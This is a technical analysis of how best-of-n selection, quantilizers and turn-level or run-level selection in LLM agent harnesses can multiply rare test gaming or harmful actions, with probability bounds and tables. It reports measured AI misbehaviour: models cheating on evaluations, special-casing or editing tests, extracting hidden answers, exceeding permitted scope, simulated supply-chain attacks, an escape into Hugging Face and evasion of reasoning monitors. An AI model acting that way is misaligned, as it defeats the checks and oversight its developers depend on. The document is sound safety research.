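If the designer already knows the cut-off score for the top tenth, the harness can draw candidates one at a time and return the first that reaches it, which takes ten draws on average. If a draw reaches the cut-off with probability w, the procedure makes every acceptable candidate 1/w times as likely, so it is exactly a quantilizer with q = w. Beirami and colleagues, who call this procedure "rewind-and-repeat", found that it raises the score more than best-of-n for the same amount of computation, but at a higher KL divergence.

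However, w varies from task to task. A cut-off that a tenth of candidates reach on easy tasks may admit only one in 1,000 on a hard one, which raises the ratio cap from 10 to 1,000. The common practice of rerunning an agent until its tests pass has this weakness. On the impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues built, which an agent can pass only by gaming the tests, a harness that retried indefinitely would always end with a gamed solution, however rare gaming was on a single attempt. Stopping after N attempts caps the ratio at N.

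### Why the ratio cap protects against rare harm

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's proposals are harmful and that the designer knows nothing else about them. A ratio cap of 10 limits the chance of selecting a harmful proposal to 1%. A limit of 1.40 nats on the KL divergence, the value for best-of-10, would allow a far higher chance. Consider a rule that chooses harmful candidates 29% of the time and divides the other 71% among the harmless ones in proportion to their original probabilities. The harmful candidates then have a ratio of 290 and the harmless ones a ratio of 0.71. The divergence is

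0.29 ln 290 + 0.71 ln 0.71 ≈ 1.64 − 0.24 = 1.40 nats.

The large ratio adds little because the formula takes its logarithm, and the slight reduction in everything else offsets part of it.

Limiting the chi-squared divergence gives more protection than limiting KL, but less than the cap. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied systems that first remove candidates with an imperfect safety filter and then rank the rest. They show that if unsafe candidates make up a share p of those that pass the filter, a selector with chi-squared divergence D can raise that share by at most √(D p(1 − p)). The next table applies each limit separately, using the values for best-of-10.

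| Limit | Highest chance of harm if 1 in 1,000 proposals is harmful | If 1 in 1,000,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 4.26 | 6.6% | 0.21% |
| KL divergence of 1.40 nats | 29% | 13% |
| Total variation of 0.70 | 70% | 70% |

Making the harmful proposals a thousand times rarer makes the cap's limit a thousand times lower, but lowers the KL limit only from 29% to 13%. Best-of-10 satisfies all four limits, so its risk is at most the 1% that the cap allows. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same protection, although a designer who knew only that its divergence is 2.30 nats could not rule out a risk as high as 43%.

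The difference also matters for training. Developers who use reinforcement learning often penalize the KL divergence between the trained model and the one they started from. The optimal model under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its score, so an output with an extreme score can become enormously more likely than it was. The penalty limits the average shift but doesn't cap how much the probability of a single rare output can increase.

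Even a ratio cap only bounds the worst case, because the outcome also depends on which outputs are scored wrongly. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that we can't tell which methods are more vulnerable from their distance from the starting distribution. A score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm at any n. But a small shift from the starting distribution can do a great deal of harm if it favours an exploit that the model already proposes fairly often.

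### A bound for any selector

The cap of n doesn't depend on choosing the highest score. Let B be any set of candidates, such as all those that game, and let p be its probability under the proposal distribution. A selector can return a member of B only if at least one of the n draws belongs to B. Each draw misses B with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Whatever the selector does,

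chance of selecting from B ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

If B contains a single candidate, dividing by p shows that its probability ratio is at most n. The proof holds when the selector is a language model that reads and compares the proposals, as in the system of Bhandari and colleagues, and even when an adversary designed the selector. It also holds for soft best-of-n, the method of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which picks one of the n draws at random, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

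| Gaming rate among proposals | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 33% | 80% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Wachi and colleagues construct a case that reaches the bound exactly. A model has two possible outputs, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe output has probability ε, and both the safety filter and the reward model misjudge it. Best-of-n returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The average errors of the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero as ε does, so either could look excellent in testing. Even so, on the order of 1/ε draws are enough to make the unsafe output the likely choice.

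The bound also holds for averages over many tasks with different gaming rates. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^n flattens as p rises, so its average across tasks is never higher than its value at the average gaming rate. If the gaming rate on SWE-bench Verified were 0.2%, the minimum CAISI counted, choosing among ten independent runs could raise it to 2% at most. At the 33% that Zhong and colleagues measured for o3 on impossible problems under their strict prompt, the limit for ten draws is 98%, too high to be a useful bound.

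A good selector can do much better than the bound. If the selector for the date function also tested candidates on unseen dates, correct repairs would rank first, and best-of-4 would return one whenever any of the four draws was correct, which is 87% of the time. Wachi and colleagues distinguish the chance that an unsafe candidate enters the pool from the chance that it then outranks every safe one. In their experiments, the chance of outranking every safe candidate grew with the number of draws and accounted for the rise in unsafe choices. In theory, if the highest scores belong disproportionately to unsafe candidates, the chance of an unsafe choice approaches 100% as n grows.

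### When candidates are not independent draws

The proof treats each candidate as a fresh draw from one proposal distribution, and many agent systems don't work that way.

Revision is the most common exception. An agent might attempt the date function, see which tests failed, and try again with the failed attempt in its history. The second attempt comes from a different distribution because the model is now responding to a failure. To use invented numbers, suppose a fresh attempt games the tests 2% of the time and an attempt that follows a failure games them 20% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten fresh attempts games the tests is 18%. For a first attempt and nine revisions, it is 87% if every honest attempt fails. Someone who measured the 2% rate on first attempts and applied the bound would greatly underestimate the risk.

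The bound holds again if the harness counts each complete run, including revisions, as one candidate and starts every run from the same clean state. In that case, p is the gaming rate of finished runs, which may be much higher than that of first attempts. The clean state matters because an agent that edits a shared test file changes the task for every later run.

A different problem arises when a model can see its earlier candidates while writing new ones. A harness might ask for ten different approaches in a single response to avoid ten copies of the same idea. After listing the obvious repairs, the model may turn to editing the tests because that is different. Suppose each position in the list has a 10% chance of containing a gamed approach, but every list contains exactly one. The selector can then choose a gamed approach every time, whereas with ten independent draws it could do so at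 most 65% of the time.

This example still satisfies the weaker limit, np, which doesn't require independence. The selected candidate is one of the n, so its hidden cost can't exceed the total for all n. If each candidate individually follows the proposal distribution, the expected total is n times the average cost of a single draw. Correlation between draws can therefore weaken the guarantee only from 1 − (1 − p)^n to np. Both limits fail when later candidates come from a worse distribution than the one the designer measured.

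Changes to the prompt can have the same effect between tasks. Wahi describes a system that automatically revised its own prompt to satisfy a language-model judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Every later candidate came from the revised prompt, so a gaming rate measured under the old prompt would no longer apply.

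Tree search breaks the condition because it scores partial solutions, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. The finished candidates therefore share early steps, and the score has already influenced them before the final choice. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and other stepwise procedures from their results. Selecting an action at every turn of an agent's task is also stepwise. Even if the draws at each turn are independent, the cap of n applies only to a single turn, and the caps multiply over a run.

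## Selecting single actions, plans or whole runs

A harness can choose an action at every turn before executing it, choose a written plan before the work begins, or let several complete runs finish and keep one. All three could be called best-of-4, but their effects on a whole run differ greatly.

### Selecting the next action

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) selects actions with a trained critic, a second language model that predicts how a run will end. At each turn, the harness samples four actions from the same history and the critic assigns each a value. Only the highest-valued action runs, so the effects of the other three remain unknown.

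The critic was trained on 80,000 runs, each labelled 1 if it solved its software issue and 0 otherwise. Its score is roughly the chance that the run will succeed if the agent takes this action and then carries on as usual. If the evaluation that produced the labels accepted special-casing as well as real repairs, the critic would learn to give high scores to steps that lead to either. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, selecting actions this way raised the success rate of a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 22.8% to 32.4%. Adding candidates helped up to about eight, beyond which the critic could not distinguish them well enough.

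Selection also raised the critic's average values for failed runs, because the critic had steered those runs towards situations that it overrated. Zainullina and colleagues call this value hacking. It shows that an error in the score can build up over a run when the selector acts at every turn, though this is different from gaming the tests. Zainullina and colleagues suggest repeatedly retraining the critic on the misleading runs it finds.

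A separately trained critic isn't essential. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) drew four or eight actions per turn from TMAX-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on terminal tasks, and used language models to choose among them. They compared three methods, in which the selector picked from the whole list, graded each action separately, or compared the actions in pairs, which takes 28 comparisons for eight candidates.

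On a set of terminal tasks, TMAX-9B's success rate rose from 50.0% to 51.0% when it chose from a list of eight of its own proposed actions, and to 54.8% when it compared them in pairs. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, chose from the list, the rate reached 68.0%. TMAX-9B proposed the actions in every case, so it must often have proposed better actions than the ones it would have executed by itself and failed to recognize them.

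In both systems the candidates at a given turn are independent draws, because the model writes each one without access to the others. Kang and colleagues' selectors receive the proposed commands but not the reasoning that produced them. If an agent had decided in its reasoning to special-case the date function, the selector would receive only the edit and would have to recognize the trick from the code.

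Turn-level selection can also be added to a commercial agent without changing its harness or model. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) present TurboAgent, a program that sits between Claude Code and the model provider. For each request, it gets several responses in parallel, has a judge model compare them, and returns the winner to Claude Code.

### Selecting a plan

Plan-level selection separates deciding what to do from doing it. Agents that operate graphical interfaces can do this on a small scale. Bhandari and colleagues describe how GTA1 samples several proposals for the next action and judges them before locating where on the screen to act. For a longer task such as the date function, a harness could request several outlines of a repair, have a selector pick one, and let the agent carry it out without further selection. The outlines are independent if each comes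 from a separate request. Because nothing has run yet, the selector can score the outlines only by judging their text.

The probability of a run that starts with a plan is the probability of the plan times the probability of the run given that plan. Selecting among plans changes only the probability of the plan, so choosing the best of four plans makes any complete run at most four times as likely, however many turns the agent takes afterwards.

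The cap is low because the selector has little control over what the agent does after an outline is chosen. An agent given the outline "find out why leap years fail and fix the cause" can still give up and edit the tests. Selecting on outlines alone can filter out plans to game the tests, but not gaming that begins during the work.

### Selecting among finished runs

Zainullina and colleagues also used their critic to choose among complete runs, by comparing its values for each run's last action. With ten independent runs, the success rate on the 50 problems rose from 22.8% to 37.6%. Combining this with selection at every turn raised the rate to 44.1%.

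Their harness also selects among attempts within a run. If an attempt ends without the agent submitting a solution, for example because it has filled its context window, the harness starts again, up to ten more times. It returns one of up to 11 attempts, so this rule alone has a ratio cap of 11. Choosing among ten such runs raises the cap to 110, before counting any selection at individual turns.

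Kwok and colleagues use a general-purpose model as the judge. For Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks, they drew five independent runs per task from GPT-5.5 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare them in pairs. The judge scores both runs on a 20-step scale. The harness averages over all 20 steps, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one, instead of using the most likely score. This nearly eliminates ties. The harness repeats the scoring eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets the specification, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors.

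The harness uses a tournament of these comparisons to select one run. It first arranges the runs in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each run appears once in each position in the judge's prompt and any preference for a position tends to cancel out. It then compares every run with the few leaders and returns the run with the best average record. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1% with the same runs, so the judge achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

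For SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues drew one run from each of three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5). These runs are independent but don't share a proposal distribution, so the cap of 3 applies relative to the average of the three models, not the safest one. If two models gamed 0.1% of the time and the third gamed 12% of the time, a selector could return a gamed run in up to 12.2% of cases, which is about three times the average rate but 122 times the rate of the safer models. Adding a model for variety can therefore remove the protection gained by choosing the others carefully.

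Some systems use tests to select among runs. Bhandari and colleagues cite CodeMonkeys, which generates several candidate repairs and tests them before choosing a final edit. Tests are easy to run and objective, but they can't detect code that special-cases the tested dates. A judge that reads the whole run might notice how the agent reached its result.

One of Kwok and colleagues' examples shows how unreliable that reading can be. The task was to speed up a database query without changing its results. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs directly. In the failed run, it created a new database and never checked the results on the original one. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified this difference but understated its importance. When it gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the runs tied in 88 of 100 repetitions. With the averaged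 20-step score, the successful run won 77 times and the failed run 23.

### Copies of the environment and effects that last

Run-level selection needs a separate, clean copy of the environment for each run. This is easy on a benchmark, where every task starts from a stored image, but much harder when an agent works directly on somebody's computer. Bhandari and colleagues point out that the user's machine is then the sandbox, and it is unclear where the other copies would come from.

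Copying an environment halfway through a run is harder still. Many coding agents work in Docker containers, which package a program with the files and software it needs. Zainullina and colleagues explain that the available tool for saving a running container can't reliably preserve shared memory or communication between processes, and that restored background processes may lose their links to one another. Replaying the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow and may not reproduce the same state, because timing and outside systems vary. These obstacles rule out search methods that return to an earlier state and try something else. Turn-level selection avoids them because it compares candidate actions before running any.

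Copies of the environment also can't undo effects outside it. If an agent emails a customer during its work, and the harness completes four runs and keeps one, the customer may receive four messages. For irreversible harm that occurs during a run, the expected total is four times that of a single run, whichever run the selector keeps. Turn-level selection avoids this multiplication because discarded actions never take effect.

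The disadvantage of turn-level selection is that the selector has to predict what a command will do. Kang and colleagues trained a version of TMAX-9B to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, then studied their remaining disagreements. Another model judged some of these to be clear errors by the smaller selector, and 67.4% of those errors concerned what a command would do or whether it could run at all. The two selectors ranked the same action first in 68% of situations during the first four turns, but in only 54% between turns 17 and 32. A run-level selector can use the actual output of every command instead of predicting it.

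Turn-level selection can still raise success rates at a lower token cost. With the trained selector and eight candidates per turn, Kang and colleagues matched the 57.1% success rate of choosing among five complete runs, at about a third of the estimated token cost. Combining both methods, with three runs, raised the rate to 66.3%. None of these figures measures gaming. Kang and colleagues also say that reliable task completion does not establish that the commands are safe, and they recommend keeping restricted permissions, isolation and human approval for irreversible actions.

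### How the cap compounds over a run

The probability of a complete run is a product. At each turn, it includes the probability that the agent takes a particular action given the history so far, and the probability that the environment responds in a particular way. Turn-level selection changes the first kind of factor and leaves the second alone, so the environment's factors cancel when we divide the probability after selection by the probability before it. For a run of T turns, this leaves

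r(run) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T,

where each r is the probability ratio of the action at that turn. With best-of-4, each factor is at most 4, so the ratio for the run is at most 4^T.

In one configuration that Bhandari and colleagues tested, an agent with four candidates per turn averaged 41 turns. The cap for a run of that length is 4^41, or about 5 × 10^24, while the cap for run-level best-of-4 is 4. Combining the methods multiplies their caps, so the cap is 4^42 when choosing among four 41-turn runs built by turn-level best-of-4.

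The KL divergence grows by addition, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The divergence for a run is the expected total of the divergences at its turns, averaged over runs as they occur under selection. By the bound of Beirami and colleagues, each turn contributes at most ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.636 nats. This limit also holds when a model compares the actions without scoring them, because no selector can concentrate the probability of four independent draws more than a strict ranking does. For an average of 41 turns,

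KL ≤ 41 × 0.636 ≈ 26 nats.

By the same formula, a harness that selected only among complete runs would need about 580 billion runs to reach 26 nats. The true divergence may be much lower, because a model often proposes the same short command several times, which leaves the selector nothing to choose between. But a guarantee has to use the upper limit, and a limit of 26 nats would allow a one-in-200-billion outcome to become nearly certain.

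The same compounding makes turn-level selection useful. Zainullina and colleagues give the example of a model that makes each decision correctly 80% of the time and can't recover from mistakes. Its chance of completing 41 turns without a mistake is 0.8^41, or about 0.01%. With four candidates at every turn and a perfect selector, a mistake occurs only when all four candidates are wrong, and the chance of a run without mistakes rises to 94%. Choosing the best of four complete runs would raise it only to 0.04%. A ratio cap limits good outcomes as strictly as bad ones, so a harness that holds the cap for the whole run at 4 can't keep the full benefit of turn-level selection.

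### When one action is enough to game

The cap of 4^41 is a worst case over all possible runs, and many kinds of gaming come nowhere near it. Suppose that a single action, such as overwriting the expected values in the tests, is enough to game the task. Suppose also that the model proposes such an action with a probability of 0.05% at each turn, whatever has happened before. Without selection, the chance that the agent takes one during 41 turns is

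1 − 0.9995^41 ≈ 2.0%.

With best-of-4 at every turn, the harness draws 4 × 41 = 164 actions. The agent can game only if at least one of them is a gaming action, so even a selector that always prefers gaming can't raise the chance above

1 − 0.9995^164 ≈ 7.9%.

Run-level best-of-4 has the same limit, because four runs of 41 turns also contain 164 actions. If gaming takes one action, best-of-4 multiplies its chance by at most 4 at either level, even though the caps differ vastly.

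The chance of gaming also grows with the length of the run. Over 200 turns, it would be 9.5% without selection and up to 33% with four candidates per turn. A rate that looks negligible for single actions may therefore be significant for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays at 0.05% whatever has happened earlier in the run. If the selector favours actions that often bring the agent into contact with the test files, proposals to game the tests may become more common as the run goes on, and the limit would then have to be calculated from the higher rate.

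### When gaming takes several steps

An agent might game the date function in three steps. It copies the expected numbers from the tests into a data file, makes the function look up its answers there, and removes the original calculation as unused code. Each step might look like progress to a selector that evaluates one command at a time.

If each of k steps has a probability p when its turn comes, the model completes the sequence with probability p^k. Turn-level best-of-n can raise the probability of each step to 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the chance of the whole sequence becomes

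(1 − (1 − p)^n)^k ≤ (np)^k.

The increase is at most a factor of n^k, or 4^k for best-of-4. The following figures are for a 5% probability at each step and one opportunity to carry out the sequence.

| Steps needed | No selection | Run-level best-of-4, at most | Turn-level best-of-4, at most | Largest turn-level increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 14 times |
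| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.05% | 0.64% | 51 times |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 700 times |

Longer sequences are still less likely than shorter ones, but turn-level selection raises their probability by a much larger factor. They can become a practical concern when the agent has many chances to start one. Suppose that any three consecutive gaming steps during a run of 41 turns are enough, with the same 5% probability for each step. The chance is about 0.5% without selection and at most 1.8% with run-level best-of-4, but it can reach 19% with turn-level best-of-4. A designer who tested the agent without selection could therefore greatly underestimate how often it would game runs when deployed with turn-level selection.

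This increase requires the selector to favour every step. Factors below 1 also multiply, so a step that looks bad in isolation can stop the sequence. With four candidates per turn, an action whose score quantile is 0.2 has a ratio of 4 × 0.2³, or 0.03. If two steps of a three-step sequence have the maximum ratio of 4 and the third has this low one, selection makes the sequence about half as likely as before. A turn-level selector is therefore most useful against gaming that requires a conspicuous step, such as deleting a test, and most dangerous when the agent can reach the same result through steps that each look reasonable.

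Run-level selection has the opposite strengths. A judge that reads the finished run can detect that the lookup table came from the test file, and even if it misses the connection, selection can't make the sequence more than four times as likely. But run-level selection can't stop a harmful sequence in time to prevent its effects.

### The level at which a guarantee holds

A quantilizer's guarantee applies to whatever it samples. If it samples complete runs, as in Carey's experiments, the guarantee covers the whole run, regardless of how many steps a harmful run takes or how those steps combine.

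A quantilizer with q = 1/4 at every turn gives a guarantee of the same form for each action, but this gives a useful limit for the whole run only under stronger assumptions. Suppose that harm comes from individual actions and adds up, and that the expected hidden harm of a trusted action is at most d after every possible history. The expected hidden harm over 41 turns is then at most 41 × 4 × d, a bound that grows in proportion to the number of turns, as in the single-action example.

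The condition "after every possible history" is hard to meet, because a distribution of runs can be safe on average and still behave badly after a few rare histories. For example, people who have copied the expected answers into a data file may be quite likely to use them, but so few people do this that their behaviour barely affects the average over runs. A turn-level quantilizer can reach that point far more often, and it then draws from a distribution that the designer had no reason to trust.

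Without that assumption, a designer who wants a fixed cap of C for a run of T turns has to divide it among the turns, and each turn can have a cap of only C^(1/T). The table gives the largest share of the trusted distribution that a quantilizer may discard at each turn.

| Cap for the whole run | 10 turns | 41 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
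| 100 | 36.9% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

A cap of 4 spread evenly over 41 turns lets the quantilizer remove only the lowest-scoring 3.3% of actions at each turn. That might eliminate malformed commands, but it would rarely find the best of several reasonable ones. The designer could instead use the whole cap at one turn, choosing among four actions there and sampling a single action at every other turn. Bhandari and colleagues propose selecting at only a few turns to save computation. This would also lower the cap, since selecting among four candidates at three turns gives a cap of 64 for the run, whatever its length.

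Even a whole run may be too short a unit. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, or if its changes to a shared repository persist, one run can set up gaming in the next. With run-level best-of-4, a scheme spread over five such runs could become up to 4^5, or 1,024, times as likely. The guarantee should therefore cover the whole period in which one action can set up another. That period is a single run only if the harness restores everything the agent could have changed.

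## Are a language model's proposals a safe starting point?

Every limit on gaming so far is a multiple of the risk in a single draw, so it offers protection only if that risk is small. The argument for applying quantilization or best-of-n to a language model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's proposals are safe on average, because only a small share p of them game the task or cause other harm.
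2. Choosing among n independent proposals raises that share to at most np.
3. The chosen proposal is therefore nearly as safe as a single unselected one.

The upper bound of np is a theorem that holds for any selector, but p has to be measured. It should be measured separately for base models and for the models trained by reinforcement learning that agent harnesses use.

### Base models as imitators of people

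A quantilizer needs a distribution that its designer can sample many times without meeting a bad action, and nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, applies Taylor's idea of imitating people to language models. Since a base model continues human text, a designer could write a prompt that introduces a good person with a certain task and let the model continue with that person's account of how to do it. The continuations would approximate

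T(a) = P(a | a good person attempts the task).

The harness could then draw 1/q continuations and return the best. For the date function, most of the continuations should describe a real repair, because most conscientious programmers would make one.

*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human conduct in particular. Teachers may leave some failures out of the score, but they should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. This assumes that the same person wrote the score and supplied the demonstrations. A base model learns from millions of people who had no part in writing the test suite, and some of them may routinely do things that the tests don't check for.

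The prompt also can't guarantee a good person. A description by someone who only believes himself to be good would fit it equally well.

A harder problem arises when the designer wants more than ordinary human performance. As the post points out, a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. The designer could instead ask for a good and extremely capable person, but this request is itself a form of selection. If the model treated the prompt as an exact condition, Bayes' rule would give

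P(a | good and capable) ≤ P(a | good) / P(capable | good).

If one good person in 1,000 is extremely capable, prompting for a good and extremely capable person can make an output at most 1,000 times as likely as prompting for a good person alone. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has the same ratio cap. Adding best-of-4 selection would raise the cap to 4,000, with only a factor of four coming from the harness's sampling. Real models follow prompts loosely, so even this cap may not hold.

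Capable people can also do more damage by accident. The post gives the example of an imitated biologist whose beneficial invention makes engineered pandemics more likely, though it notes that any increase in human ability carries this danger. Heavy sampling adds another danger because it reaches continuations whose imagined authors are increasingly unlike anyone alive. Such an author might be a biologist better than any who exists, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

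Prompting and sampling can reinforce each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one continuation in 100,000 imitates a deceptive AI, one in 1,000 shows extreme capability, and all the deceptive ones are among the capable ones. A prompt for capability then raises the deceptive share to 1%, and best-of-10 could raise it to 9.6%, nearly 10,000 times the original share.

The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the model it samples from. Any gain in power comes with a matching loss of safety and requires many samples. Selecting the top fraction q provides log₂(1/q) bits of optimization and takes about 1/q samples, so 10 bits take about 1,024 samples. A developer might do better to use that computation for a larger model or longer training.

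### Replies to the objection

One commenter on the post replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than agents built without one, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require heavy filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. That is a fair account of Taylor's aim, but it assumes that the training distribution is safe, which is the point in question. The commenter agreed that an unsafe training distribution was a bigger worry than the trade-off between filtering and safety. To avoid repeating the sampling, the commenter suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs.

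Another comment argues that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Taylor's inequality needs only a finite average cost, but the objection still matters in practice. A designer must estimate the average from samples, and a sample of ordinary size will usually miss an enormous but very rare cost. The post's author doubted that useful limits on the cost exist.

Another proposal is to raise capability gradually. If the training data include rewards, as recordings of a video game do, a designer can build a quantilizer by asking the model for behaviour with a reward in the top 5%. Feeding the results back into the training data shifts the whole distribution upwards, so the same request then produces better play. But this also means that the trusted distribution no longer stays fixed. If each round trained a model only on the top 5% of the previous round, the ratio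 cap relative to human play would be 20 after one round and 8,000 after three. Mixing in older data would slow this growth. The post describes the scheme as somewhat better than asking for superhuman work directly, but says that a continuous path could still lead from a median human to a dangerous model.

These arguments rely on imagined samples, so they can't establish a value of p for base models. Base models are also awkward to use as agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used instruction-tuned models even for simple grid games, because smaller models with only pretraining often produced invalid actions.

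### Gaming rates of models trained by reinforcement learning

The argument from human conduct is weaker for models that a developer has rewarded for passing tests, for reasons given in the next section. Measurements of these models vary greatly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a hidden string in a simulated environment. Each task permits some kinds of hacking and rules out others. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, a language-model monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run and flagged any action that was out of scope or against the rules. None of the prompts told the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, each of five models made 475 runs, with these results:

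| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little. AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes the differences largely to how developers trained each model.

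The percentages count all attempts, successful or not, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If it missed a fifth of them, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be nearly 16%. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. A selector that relied on an agent's reasoning or final report would miss many of these runs.

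METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there were more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

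METR gives no percentage, but its estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which implies that METR had flagged every run on them. For those tasks p was 100% in the sample, so no selector could have returned an honest run.

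The same average rate of gamed runs can arise in very different situations. If every task had a 12.6% chance of a gamed run, a bad selector choosing among eight runs could raise the rate to 66%. If an eighth of the tasks always produced gamed runs and the others never did, the average would be about the same, but no selector could change it.

Çağatan and Zhao tested four models in small grid worlds. Each world's program computes an observed reward, which is the score, and a hidden reward for what the designer wanted, so the study needed no human or language-model judge. Each model played 100 episodes. In one world, a shortcut leads through a hazardous area, and a supervisor is present only some of the time. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4.

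That gap is a difference between two averages, not a gaming rate, so it can't serve as p. Part of it may also reflect confusion, because the prompt never explained the goal. In a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.4 without being told, which Çağatan and Zhao take as evidence that a vague prompt is not the main cause. The Thinking model also earned the highest observed reward, so ranking the different models' runs by that reward would have favoured honest laps in this race.

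A smaller comparison, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's o3 and o1-preview and three Claude models in four scenarios, some adapted from earlier tests by METR and the research group Palisade. o3 gamed the scenarios by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the judge and one of the models tested, so its good result deserves some caution.

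### One model, many rates

After its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model hard or impossible tasks and checks whether it exceeds its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in an AISI simulation in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out an unsanctioned attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

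Astra was far safer than Sol in OpenAI's evaluation but far less safe in AISI's. Both results can be correct. The models may also have behaved differently in AISI's test if they recognized that it was a simulation, and AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its results.

Tests closer to everyday use give much lower rates. OpenAI simulated both models on internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If Sol had the same number of tasks, its rate was about 0.13%. The published rates for Sol therefore range from 0.13% to 48%, a more than 300-fold difference. Some of this difference comes from what the investigators counted, and some from the difficulty of the tasks.

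Comparisons between generations depend on the test too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the GPT-5.6 models were more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond a user's intent in agentic coding, yet on AISI's cyber tasks Sol and GPT-5.5 were about equal. A designer who wants a value for p has to measure it with the same model, prompt, harness and kind of task as in deployment. METR also notes that the exact wording of prompts and instructions can change the cheating rate.

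The measurements also depend on detecting violations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning, mainly when instructed to in tests.

### From a measured rate to a worst case

For best-of-n, the highest possible rate after selection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a quantilizer that uses the model's own proposals as its trusted distribution, it is

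min(1, p/q).

The table applies both limits to rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and to a 0.9% rate from Terminal-Bench, discussed in the section on experiments with acting agents. The table assumes that the harness selects among complete, independent runs.

| Rate in a single run | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 | Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | Quantilizer, q = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (Sol, serious flags on coding tasks) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
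| 0.9% (Terminal-Bench) | 3.6% | 7% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 6.3% (Sol, AISI simulation) | 23% | 41% | 25% | 50% |
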